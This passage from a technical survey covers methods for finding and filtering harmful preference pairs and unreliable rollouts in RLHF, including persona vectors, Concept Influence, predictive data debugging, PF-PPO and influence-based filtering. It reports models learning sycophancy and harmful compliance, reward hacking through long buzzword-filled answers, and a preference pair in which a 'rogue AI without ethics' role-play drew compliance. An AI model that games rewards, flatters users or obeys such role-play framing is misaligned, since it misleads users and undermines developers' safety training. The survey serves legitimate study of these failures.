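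The probe builds on persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector represents a character trait such as malice or sycophancy. It is the average activation over responses that show the trait minus the average over responses that do not. To score a training example, Chen and colleagues compare its response with the one that the model would have written itself:

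v · [a(training response) − a(model's own response)].

Here v is the persona vector, and an example scores high if its response shows more of the trait than the model's own response does. Xiao and Aranguri replaced the trait with an observed change in behaviour, and the model's own response with the rejected one.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) show in *Concept Influence* how such scores relate to influence functions. They argue that measuring influence on a single answer can mislead, because an answer contains much besides the behaviour of interest. For example, when they asked a badly fine-tuned model about revenge, it recommended buying a weapon and mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom-of-speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training data about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence traced it to data about historical oppression, conspiracy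 theories and crime.

Concept Influence keeps the influence formula g_target · H⁻¹g_pair but defines g_target as the gradient of the model's activation along v instead of the gradient of a loss on one answer. The result estimates how much a training example strengthens the trait. It is slow to compute, but developers can speed it up by ignoring curvature and assuming that a shift in activations on the training example carries over unchanged to the test prompt. The formula then reduces to the dot product of v with the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. Replacing that gradient with a difference in activations gives Chen and colleagues' formula, so persona vectors are a rough approximation of Concept Influence.

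Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, not counting the time to invert the Hessian, while Chen and colleagues' formula took 142 seconds. An even simpler filter, which leaves out the model's own response and only measures how strongly the training response activates v, took 57 seconds.

Whether the approximation is good enough depends on the data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong, and tried to remove the ones that made the model malicious. Concept Influence worked best on all four. The faster methods did well on bad medical advice and misaligned opinions, but the simplest filter sometimes failed completely on mathematics problems with wrong solutions, where nothing in the text looks malicious.

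On OASST1, a real dataset of conversations written by people, the simplest filter did best overall. Training on the 5 percent of examples it rated safest gave a malice score of 0.8 out of 100, compared with 2.3 for training on the full dataset, while the score for conversational ability stayed the same. Both malice scores are low, so there was little harm to remove. All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they do not directly show how well Concept Influence would rank preference pairs.

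### Describing a dataset in words

All these methods need a known behaviour or trait to look for. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) start from the dataset instead and list which differences between responses predict the one people prefer.

The method first turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses such a list in terms of a few active features, then learns 32 features from these differences. On average, four are active for each pair. A language model describes what distinguishes the responses in five pairs where a feature is strongly active, for example "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the method discards any description that does not predict where the feature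 is active.

Only then do the labels come in. For each feature, a regression estimates

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the feature's value for the pair and ℓ is the difference in length between responses A and B. Including ℓ separates the effect of the feature from the general preference for longer answers. Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in the response's win rate:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
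|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| SHP (Reddit) | Uses slang or informal language | +7% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |

Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF show opposite preferences on refusals, so a developer who mixes them trains on contradictory feedback. A person still needs to read the pairs behind each description. For example, the pairs suggest that annotators disliked mentions of sustainability because the topic was irrelevant to the question, although the result on its own looks like hostility to environmental concerns. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic even where it is relevant.

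Movva and colleagues also used the refusal feature to find pairs to correct. In Chatbot Arena, pairs with high values of the feature usually contained a proper refusal of a toxic request and an unsafe answer, and users overwhelmingly voted for the unsafe answer. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model on the original data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The model chose the safe answer on 8.9 percent of the safety questions, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. After they reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the highest values, accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2 percent. Scores on the other parts of the benchmark, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error.

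The votes were probably sincere, so the correction changed accurate labels because they rewarded the wrong quality. Even after the correction, the reward model was wrong on more than half of the safety questions, and Movva and colleagues did not train a policy with it.

A short list of features leaves out much of what drives people's choices. The features scored 0.672 at predicting preferences, compared with 0.766 for a full reward model and 0.5 for guessing. Embeddings are also unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, so Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively right answers before the analysis.

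### Predicting what one model will learn

A description of annotators' preferences is not enough to predict what a given model will learn from them. Goodfire's predictive data debugging therefore builds its features from the activations of the model about to be trained. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Dolci, the dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 used for OLMo 3.

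They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's supervised examples and trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from that kind of model. Single features can be very narrow, such as bold text in one particular format, so they grouped features that tend to be active together. They also sorted the preference pairs into groups according to the subjects and styles that appear in either response. For a group of pairs k and a group of features m, the method computes

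D = (average of u inside k) − (average of u outside k),

where u measures how much more often the features in m appear in the chosen response than in the rejected one. Suppose that refusal features lean toward the chosen response by 0.05 in most of the dataset, but toward the rejected response by 0.20 in pairs about crime fiction. D is then −0.25, and training should make the model less likely to refuse when the subject is crime fiction. Subtracting the outside average matters because chosen responses may be longer and so activate more features of every kind.

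To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model with DPO and compared its responses to Dolci prompts before and after training. The predictions explained 90 percent of the variation in how much the feature groups changed. A second version of the method sorts pairs by prompt, which can separate refusals of dangerous requests from refusals of harmless ones. This version explained 58 percent, probably because many prompt groups each make up only about 0.1 percent of the data, or some 260 pairs. Both figures describe changes in features on prompts from the training data, not the share of new behaviours that the method names correctly.

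The method also pointed to pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, often because a fictional setting made the requests seem acceptable. In one example from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the prompt casts the model as a rogue AI in a world without ethics and asks it to find a dealer. The chosen response plays along and the rejected one refuses. After DPO on Dolci, the model did worse on safety tests, as predicted.

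Once developers know which feature is to blame, they can filter the pairs or change the reward. Reward shaping subtracts a multiple of the feature's score s from the reward:

r′ = r − λs.

A larger λ discourages the feature more. Developers reverse the sign to encourage a feature, such as refusing harmful requests. In tests on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can only prevent learning from the removed pairs, whereas reward shaping can strengthen the intended behaviour.

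Bhalla and colleagues also planted a habit of mentioning goblins by rewriting the responses to 5 percent of the prompts in both the supervised and the preference data. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated benchmark questions. Filtering and reward shaping both greatly reduced the habit. However, they targeted it with a direction built from separate examples of goblin talk, so this part of the test is better evidence that they could suppress a known habit than that they could discover an unknown one.

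### Finding a behaviour nobody was looking for

Behaviours that nobody had planted provide better evidence of discovery. One group of pairs in Dolci rewarded stories in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. After DPO, the model readily wrote such stories. Ai2 (2026) contrasts this case with the increase in harmful compliance, which researchers already knew to test for.

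A standard test can also miss a behaviour it was designed to measure. General sycophancy scores barely changed after DPO on Dolci, but the model had started to praise users who asked nonsensical physics questions. The prompt-based version of the method revealed this because it analysed physics prompts separately. A sycophancy probe found few clearly sycophantic pairs elsewhere in the data.

Finding these narrow behaviours was easier than correcting them. Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress physics sycophancy, the odd fan fiction, a tendency to recognise benchmark questions, and invented links in answers on sensitive topics. Their best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable.

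Xiao and Aranguri propose a way to search for unknown behaviours after training. They compute a behaviour vector for each of many ordinary prompts, compare it with the vectors of randomly sampled preference pairs, and group the prompts and pairs that match. One group contained harmful requests that the model had begun to answer, along with pairs that rewarded such answers. Other groups reflected changes in formatting and longer greetings. Xiao and Aranguri do not claim that this search alone would have revealed the role of formatting instructions.

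In another group, the model had also begun to comply with harmful requests, even though the matching pairs rewarded refusal. A ranking cannot explain why the model learned the opposite of what those pairs reward. *Where do LLM values come from* makes this objection after applying Xiao and Aranguri's score to OLMo 3, which had learned during DPO to validate a user's psychotic beliefs. The highest-scoring pair favoured compliance and the lowest-scoring one favoured refusal. But every ranking has a top pair, whatever the behaviour or its cause, so only retraining without the top pairs can show that they mattered.

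One alternative is to average over the whole dataset and predict its overall effect. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used differences in activations to predict how DPO would change the values OLMo 3 expresses, such as caution or ambition. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741. Results across a wider set of models and datasets in *Where do LLM values come from* were less conclusive, and much of the predictable change may be a change in how often the model refuses.

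In those experiments, a random 1 percent of a dataset gave nearly the same predictions as the whole. The signal must therefore be spread across many pairs, so removing the few thousand highest-ranked pairs would leave most of it in place.

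## Discarding responses that the reward model scores unreliably

A reward model trained on cleaned preference pairs still makes some errors, and these affect the policy when the reward model scores its rollouts. A rollout filter needs to identify unreliable scores in each new batch with little compute, and the simplest method uses the score itself.

### Middling scores are the least informative

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, studied programming tasks, where unit tests show whether a response is correct. They had a model write 10 responses to each of the 164 Python problems in HumanEval and scored them with a reward model trained on preference pairs. They grouped responses with similar scores, calculated the share of correct responses in each group and repeated the process ten times. The share was about the same each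 time for high and low scores but varied more for middling scores. The same pattern appeared on four other sets of programming and mathematics problems.

A likely reason is that some responses are easy to judge, such as those that match a familiar solution or contain an obvious mistake. Novel approaches are harder for both people and reward models to judge.

But part of the pattern would appear by chance. The share of correct responses in a random group of 50 typically varies by about 7 percentage points if half of all responses at that score are correct, but by only about 3 if 95 percent are. Still, a middling score is a poor guide to whether a particular response is correct.

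### Keeping the best and the worst

Policy filtration for PPO (PF-PPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues built on this finding, changes only which rollouts PPO trains on:

1. The policy writes N responses to a prompt.
2. The reward model scores and ranks them.
3. The filter picks responses at random, with a fixed probability for each rank.
4. PPO updates the policy on the picked responses as if they were an ordinary sample.

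Each filter is defined by its probabilities of picking each response. "Best-of-N" always picks the top response, and "best-worst" picks the top or the bottom one with equal probability. "Best-random" picks the top response half the time and otherwise picks one of the rest at random. In the programming experiments, the filter kept an average of two of the N = 5 responses.

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a programming problem. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the advantage be a response's score minus the average score of the responses kept:

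| Rank | Score | Correct? | Advantage, all kept | Advantage, best and worst kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Yes | +0.8 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Yes | +0.4 | Dropped |
| 3 | 0.3 | No | +0.2 | Dropped |
| 4 | 0.2 | No | +0.1 | Dropped |
| 5 | 0.0 | Yes | −0.1 | Dropped |
| 6 | −0.1 | Yes | −0.2 | Dropped |
| 7 | −0.4 | No | −0.5 | Dropped |
| 8 | −0.6 | No | −0.7 | −0.75 |

Without a filter, training reinforces two wrong responses and discourages two correct ones. These four errors make up 20 percent of the total size of the advantages. With the filter, both remaining advantages have the right sign and are twice the previous average size. But the filter also drops response 2, which may contain a different correct solution.

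Best-random works partly because it picks the top response so often that the average score of the picked responses rises to 0.44. Responses 3 and 4 now fall below average, so training discourages them whenever the filter picks them. Training also discourages the correct responses 5 and 6 more strongly than before.

Changing the average score can have side effects, because PPO's value function learns that average from the responses it is trained on. *EasyPPO* (2026) describes this problem with a filter that drops responses cut off at the length limit. When both the policy and the value function trained only on completed responses, the scores of those responses rose, but eventually almost every response reached the limit. Training no longer directly encouraged the policy to finish. Using all responses for the value function restored that incentive but did not by itself make training stable.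 PF-PPO also trains its value function only on the kept responses, although best-worst and best-random both keep some low-scoring ones.

### Choosing which ranks to keep

Zhang and colleagues choose the filter before the main training run. They apply each candidate filter to responses from an existing policy, group the kept responses by score and fit a straight line that predicts each group's true quality from its average reward. They then compute

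R² = 1 − Σ(s − ŝ)² / Σ(s − s̄)²,

where s is a group's true quality, ŝ is the line's prediction and s̄ is the average quality. R² is the share of the variation in true quality that the reward explains. For the policy after supervised fine-tuning, it was 0.886 without a filter, 0.952 for best-worst, 0.922 for best-random and 0.454 for best-of-N.

R² also depends on how much the kept responses differ in quality. If the prediction errors have a variance of 0.01, R² is 0.80 when true quality has a variance of 0.05 and 0.90 when it has a variance of 0.10. Keeping the extremes can therefore raise R² without making any individual score more accurate.

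Across the filters that Zhang and colleagues tried, a higher R² generally but not always went with better results. They report a second R² for best-random, 0.841, which would rank it below no filtering, even though best-random had the best HumanEval result.

### Results on programming and other tasks

The main experiments used a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters. Besides HumanEval, Zhang and colleagues tested it on MBPP, with 378 Python problems, and on 160 problems from LeetCode programming contests. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved with a single answer:

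| Training method | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.2 | 70.8 | 15.2 |
| DPO | 78.4 | 73.7 | 23.0 |
| PPO, one response per prompt | 78.1 | 73.8 | 25.2 |
| PPO, five responses per prompt | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
| PF-PPO, best-of-N | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
| PF-PPO, best-random | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
| PF-PPO, best-worst | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |

Much of the gain over ordinary PPO comes from generating five responses per prompt. Best-random solved only about three to five more problems on each benchmark than PPO trained on all five responses. Chance may explain part of these differences, because each method's score on each benchmark is the best of five checkpoints. A more certain benefit is that training on two responses instead of five cuts the computation for updates by 60 percent.

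Best-of-N did badly, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the lack of bad responses for comparison. They did not need to drop the middle ranks completely, since the model solved 81.9 percent of HumanEval and 76.5 percent of MBPP when they kept all ranks but weighted each response by the cube of its score's absolute value.

The benefit varied in a broader test that trained one Doubao model on many tasks. Compared with ordinary PPO, PF-PPO raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on logic and 1.7 on instruction following, but made no significant difference on 3,933 programming questions.

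### Other reasons to drop the middle

In mathematics, PF-PPO also improved results when the reward came from an answer key instead of a reward model. Accuracy on Ape210K, a set of Chinese school problems, rose from 82.1 percent with PPO to 83.8 percent. An answer key leaves little noise for the filter to remove, and the PPO baseline used only one response per prompt, so generating several responses per prompt may explain the gain.

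Another possible reason is that mediocre responses can slow training even when their scores are accurate. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy in which the log-odds of a response grow in proportion to its probability times its advantage. This product is 0.10 for a mediocre response with a probability of 0.5 and an advantage of 0.2, but 0.008 for an excellent one with a probability of 0.01 and an advantage of 0.8. The policy can therefore get stuck on the mediocre response for a long time, and giving that response a falsely low score can speed up learning. Dropping it may have a similar effect when the group also contains a better response.

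Keeping only the best and worst responses also strengthens the contrast between those that remain. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) keeps the subset of rollouts whose rewards vary most to get this contrast. If rewards are pass or fail, taking half the subset from the top and half from the bottom maximizes the variance.

### Lowering doubtful scores

PF-PPO uses only the rank of each score, so it doesn't distinguish reliable high scores from unreliable ones. Other methods estimate how uncertain each score is and give less weight to more uncertain scores. One way to estimate this uncertainty is to train several reward models, as voting methods for preference labels do, and compare their scores.

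Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how large the reduction should be. They imagine an adversary who can replace the believed distribution of a response's reward with a worse one, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The lowest reward that the adversary can achieve, including this cost, is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

If the uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ − σ²/(2β). For example, suppose response A has a mean score of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and response B has a mean of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3. At β = 0.1, A's score falls to 0.65 and B's to 0.45, so A ranks higher. At β = 0.5, the scores are 0.69 and 0.81, so B ranks higher. Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the strength of the KL penalty in policy training, but developers could choose it separately.

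The simpler bell-curve formula can overcorrect when the reward models' scores form two clusters. If eight of ten models give a response a score of 1 and two give it 0, the full formula gives 0.16 at β = 0.1. The bell-curve formula gives −0.09, which is lower than any model's score. With only five models, the variance estimate is also typically off by about 71 percent. Hahami and colleagues did not test either formula by training a policy.

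In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train one reward model to predict a range for each score, which avoids the need for multiple models. They then shrink the GRPO advantage of responses whose predicted range is wide. In their example, a user asks for a "brief and practical tip" and the model generates four responses. A concise one scores 8, but a long one full of buzzwords scores 20 and raises the average to 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the long response an advantage of +1.66 and the concise one −0.15. Their method brings the long response's advantage close to zero.

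However, the method still averages all four scores, so the concise answer remains below average and training discourages it. Dropping the long answer would lower the average to 5.3 and give the concise answer a positive advantage. Pan and colleagues showed that their ranges identify more accurate scores on existing datasets, but they did not report results for a trained policy.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did train policies. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse the sign of a response's advantage A:

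Δ = |A| / d.

The method multiplies each response's advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε controls how cautious the method is. Δ is the absolute value of the advantage divided by d, the distance between the reward model's internal representation of the response and the average for its group. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but one has d = 1 and the other is more unusual, with d = 10. If ε is 0.1, their advantages are multiplied by 0.8 and −1. Training then discourages the unusual response despite its high score, whereas PF-PPO might keep and reinforce it.

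Ono and colleagues used a larger reward model as the standard of true quality. It compared each policy's answers with reference answers written by people. The table gives the policy's win rate in percent on TL;DR, a summarization task, and AlpacaFarm, a test of instruction following:

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before policy training | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 |
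| No correction | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 |
| Variance penalty from three reward models | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.3 |
| BSPO, which changes reward model training | 40.4 | 78.3 | 31.3 |
| AdvPO, which lowers uncertain scores | 47.0 | 58.1 | 36.0 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 |

On AlpacaFarm, training without correction made the policy worse than it was before training, while SignCert-PO improved it. SignCert-PO made little difference to Qwen's summaries, though. The variance penalty lowered the win rate on both summarization tests, but its three reward models were smaller than the single model the other methods used. SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty, since true quality collapsed when that penalty was very weak.

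A reward model can also account for uncertainty as it learns to score responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds the score from a small number of active factors and treats both the factors and their weights as uncertain. On a test in which bad answers were deliberately made longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.123, compared with 0.488 for an ordinary reward model.

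### When a wrong answer gets a high score

Choosing a filter by R² requires some true scores. Unit tests provide them for programming, but for tact or helpfulness, people would have to rate a sample of responses. Ono and colleagues likewise used their standard of true quality to choose the settings for every method they compared.

A more serious problem is that the filter keeps wrong responses with high scores. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the task was to write a program that converts fractions to decimals and puts brackets around repeating digits. One response mixed two correct approaches and misplaced the opening bracket, so it would write one third as "0(.3)" instead of "0.(3)". The reward model still gave it a high score. If response 1 in the earlier example were such a mistake, the best-and-worst rule would drop the correct response 2, and training would reinforce only response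 1.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that errors in the top scores also matter most under strong optimisation. If the starting policy's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 draws 63 percent of its responses from the top-scoring tenth and less than 1 percent from the bottom half. Removing errors from the middle therefore helps it little. PF-PPO's programming experiments did not reach this level of optimisation, since R² under the best-worst filter was still 0.946 for the final policy.

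Uncertainty estimates catch some high-scoring mistakes but miss those on which all the reward models agree. The ranges that Pan and colleagues use can also become unreliable when the policy starts to write responses unlike those in the calibration data.

*Chasing the Tail* instead improves the scoring of top responses. A language model compares two excellent answers to a prompt and adds whatever distinguishes them to a list of grading criteria. On medical questions, a policy trained with the initial criteria won 21.7 percent of comparisons against a stronger model. Refining the criteria with four varied pairs of excellent answers raised this to 34.4 percent.

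## Filtering rollouts by their effect on expected reward

Influence scores estimate how the policy's expected reward would change if training left out a given rollout. This is useful because the accuracy of a rollout's reward score does not reliably show whether the rollout helps or harms training. Researchers developed these methods mostly on games and simulated robots, where performance is easy to measure, and have only begun to apply them to language models.

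### Each rollout changes the next ones

In PPO, removing one rollout also changes the rollouts that the policy generates later. Suppose a policy corrects a user's false belief for the first time and earns a high reward. Training on that rollout makes corrections more common in later rounds, and many of them also earn rewards. If the first correction were filtered out, some of the later ones might never appear.

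Influence functions and TracIn treat the training data as fixed, so neither accounts for how a change in the policy's parameters alters the rollouts it is trained on. This effect is hard to calculate because the policy samples its actions at random, so a small change in the parameters does not change the rollouts smoothly.

Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by looking at one round at a time. In each round, PPO collects a batch of records, called a buffer, and updates the policy on it several times before collecting more. The buffer doesn't change during those updates, so the TracIn approach works within the round. The scores leave out everything that happens in later rounds, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't measure the effect of removing a record from the whole run.

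### Scoring a buffer against itself

Their method, iterative influence-based filtering (IIF), needs a target that represents expected return, the total reward that the policy can expect. Measured returns vary a lot from one attempt to the next, and they depend on the policy, so there is no fixed test set. IIF therefore uses a substitute that it can compute from the buffer:

f(θ) = average of Â · log π_θ(a | s).

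Here s is a situation, a is the action the policy took in it, and Â is PPO's estimate of the advantage. The target rises when the policy makes actions with positive advantages more likely and actions with negative advantages less likely. The score of record i is the dot product

∇f · ∇L_i,

where L_i is the PPO objective for that record alone. A negative score means that training on the record lowers the target. Each round has four steps:

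1. The current policy fills a buffer.
2. IIF scores every record, using the parameters from the start of the round.
3. It drops a share p of the records with negative scores, starting with the most negative.
4. PPO updates the policy on the remaining records.

The same buffer serves as training data and as the reference, so no extra rollouts are needed, but the reference then contains the faulty advantages that the filter is supposed to find. Hu and colleagues argue that these errors largely average out. This matters because, at the start of a round, the score measures whether a record's update agrees with the average update. The gradient of L_i at that point is Â_i times the gradient of log π for that action, and ∇f is the average of these gradients over the buffer.

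Suppose a policy goes left or right at a fork with equal probability. Going right is better, and the policy's one parameter is the log-odds of going right. Ten records have advantages of 1 or −1. Seven have the correct sign and contribute a gradient of 0.5 each, while three have the wrong sign and contribute −0.5 each, so the average gradient is 0.2. Multiplying each record's gradient by this average gives a score of 0.1 for the correct records and −0.1 for the wrong ones. Dropping the wrong ones raises the average gradient to 0.5. If seven of the ten advantages have the wrong sign instead, the average is −0.2, and the filter drops the three correct records.

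IIF thus depends on PPO already moving in roughly the right direction. In a driving simulation, Hu and colleagues saw the filter fail in a round when ordinary PPO was getting worse.

### Harm from wrong advantages

Wrong advantages made many FrozenLake records harmful. They also appeared among the lowest-scoring records in MiniGrid, another navigation game, where the agent moved away from the goal and still received positive advantages.

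To measure this in FrozenLake, Hu and colleagues multiplied each advantage by a more accurate estimate from repeated play. The product is positive when the two have the same sign and negative when their signs differ. The most harmful records tend to have negative products. The paper describes a strong negative correlation between influence and this product, but its graph ranks records from most helpful to most harmful, so the negative correlation means that the product falls as records become more harmful.

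One could skip the influence scores and drop records whose advantages have the wrong sign. This worked about as well as IIF in FrozenLake but worse than ordinary PPO in MiniGrid. MiniGrid has many more possible states, so few recur within a buffer, and the improved advantage estimates were probably too noisy. A language model hardly ever reaches the same partial answer twice, so it would have to generate many continuations of each one to estimate the advantages.

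In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well PPO's value function follows a mathematical argument. They chose nine points in each answer and generated 128 continuations from each point to estimate the chance of a correct result. In one answer, the chance fell by 99 percentage points when the model wrongly wrote "The only solution is x=0", but the value function predicted a slight rise. It correctly predicted the direction of changes between neighbouring points 50.3 percent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9 percent at the last. These changes determine how much credit one part of an answer gets relative to the next, but the figures are not error rates for the advantages themselves.

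GRPO gives every part of an answer the same advantage. *ForkGRPO* (2026) examined diffusion language models, which fill in a text gradually instead of writing it from left to right. About 8 to 38 percent of the segments in failed responses raised the chance of success, and about 1 to 5 percent of those in successful responses lowered it. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) reports that when a group contains both right and wrong answers, the sign of the advantage is often correct less than half the time.

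A filter that drops whole responses cannot fix these errors, since dropping a failed answer also discards its good steps. Developers can instead improve the value function. Wang and colleagues train theirs to predict how much each token (a word or piece of a word) changes the log-odds of success, and add up the changes. After the first checkpoint, its advantages had the same sign as the estimates from continuations 15 to 20 percentage points more often than ordinary PPO's did. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 45.9 percent on mathematics tests after this training and 37.5 percent after ordinary PPO. Wang and colleagues did not compare the method with a filter. Their rewards came from checking final answers, so a faulty reward model would be an additional problem.

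### How much time IIF saves

Hu and colleagues tested IIF on six tasks, from navigating a grid to controlling a simulated two-legged walker. It matched ordinary PPO in 20 to 67 percent fewer rounds and reached PPO's best performance in 29 to 72 percent less time. Its final performance was also better on almost every task.

Dropping a similar share of records at random did worse than using no filter. This comparison matters because a filter can appear to help merely by reducing the number of rollouts processed in training, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

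The best drop rate differed between tasks. The table gives the average reduction in rounds when IIF removed different shares of the negative records:

| Share of negative records removed | FrozenLake | Acrobot | MiniGrid | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 23.5% | 29.2% | 67.5% | 28.2% |
| 25% | 30.5% | 35.1% | 60.3% | 22.7% |
| 50% | 33.7% | 36.7% | 67.0% | 10.2% |
| 100% | 32.7% | 35.0% | 75.4% | 8.9% |

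Removing every negative record eliminated most of the benefit on LunarLander, where the policy has to land a spacecraft. On MiniGrid it gave the largest average saving, but Hu and colleagues found that it tended to make training less stable and final performance worse. They suspect the same cause as with groups of preference pairs, which is that the effect of removing records together differs from the sum of their individual effects.

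For the main results, Hu and colleagues used the best rate they had found for each task, which was 50 percent for three tasks, 12.5 percent for two and 6.25 percent for the walker. Developers who must choose a rate before training will probably see smaller savings.

### Making a language model less toxic

The only language task in the study was detoxification. GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, received the first 10 to 15 tokens of a text and wrote 30 more. A hate-speech classifier served as the reward model. The test used longer, toxic comments as prompts and scored the continuations with a different classifier, so the policy could not do well just by exploiting quirks of the first one.

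Here a record is a whole response, and IIF dropped about half of the 256 responses in each round. A round took 45 seconds, including 2 seconds to calculate the scores, instead of 88. IIF also reached a higher reward than ordinary PPO with about 49 percent as many rounds. Together, the shorter and fewer rounds cut the total runtime to about a quarter.

The policy improved more per round despite training on less data, which is evidence that the scores are accurate. The shorter rounds don't add to this evidence, because dropping any half of the responses would save about as much time on updates.

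This result also depended on changing the target. With the original target, the policy improved quickly at first but then levelled off at about the same performance as ordinary PPO. The new target uses the probability of the whole response, weighted by the advantage at the last token, where the reward model's score is applied.

### Trusting the majority of the batch

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, criticise IIF for needing a special target and a tuned drop rate. Their alternative, dynamic trajectory valuation (DTV), takes the dot product of each sample's gradient with the batch's average gradient and drops every sample for which it is negative. In PPO, this dot product is almost the same as IIF's score, because IIF's target gradient is also an average over the buffer. In practice, DTV differs by dropping whole stretches of play instead of single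 actions.

A sample with a very large gradient can pull the average towards itself enough to pass the filter. Suppose nine samples have the gradient (1, 0) and a tenth has (−1, 5). The average is (0.8, 0.5), and its dot product with the tenth gradient is −0.8 + 2.5 = 1.7, so DTV keeps the tenth sample. A variant, DTV-Loo, compares each sample with the average of the others. The other nine gradients average (1, 0), which gives a dot product of −1, so DTV-Loo removes the tenth sample.

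On the simple MiniGrid task that Hu and colleagues had used, DTV-Loo learned faster than IIF, but all the methods ended with similar returns. On a harder task, finding a key and unlocking a door, both versions of DTV clearly beat IIF and ordinary PPO. IIF used a drop rate of 12.5 percent, which Hu and colleagues had chosen for the simpler task, so a different rate might have narrowed the gap.

DTV also works with GRPO. Jia and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B on school mathematics problems, averaging the results over five runs:

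| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 47.2% |
| GRPO, no filter | 48.3% |
| GRPO, 5% dropped at random | 52.1% |
| GRPO, 10% dropped at random | 45.1% |
| GRPO with DTV-Loo | 54.2% |
| GRPO with DTV | 54.8% |

Ordinary GRPO barely improved the model, so it was a weak baseline. Even random dropping beat it at one of the two rates, but the random results varied widely between runs, while DTV's results were stable.

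Removing samples that disagree with the average can also discard a real warning. Suppose a policy writes ten responses of the same risky kind. Nine turn out well and each have an advantage of 1, and one is dangerous and has an advantage of −8. The average is 0.1, so training should encourage such responses only slightly. The dangerous response opposes the average and has a negative score, and if the filter drops it, the average rises to 1 and training encourages the risky kind ten times as strongly. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* gives the general reason, which is that rollouts selected by the rewards they happened to receive no longer represent what the policy does.

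### Following a sample over several rounds

A record that lowers expected reward in one round may raise it later. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, estimate this longer effect. They consider a single use of a sample z in one update, and ask how the policy several rounds later would differ if that update had left it out. Right after the update, the parameters would differ by

Δ = (η/b) ∇ℓ(z),

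where η is the learning rate, b is the number of samples in the update and ℓ is the loss. Each later update then changes this difference:

Δ_new = (I − ηH) Δ_old + B Δ_start.

The term with H, the average curvature of the loss in that update, is the optimisation effect. Later training can enlarge the difference or shrink it, for example when other samples correct the same mistake. The term with B is the sampling effect. Δ_start is the difference at the start of the current round, when the policy collected its buffer, and B converts it into the effect of having collected different rollouts. B is zero in the round that contains z, because the buffer already exists. The score is the final Δ multiplied by the gradient of the target. The target here is the negative of the return target, so a negative score again marks a harmful sample.

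A sample's score can change sign as training continues. Suppose a model has two parameters, leaving out the sample shifts them by (−0.3, 0.2), and the target gradient is (1, 1). The score is −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, so the sample looks harmful. If each later update halves the first component of this shift and leaves the second unchanged, the score is −0.15 + 0.2 = 0.05 after one update and 0.125 after two. It becomes positive because later training reduces the sample's harmful effect but not its beneficial one.

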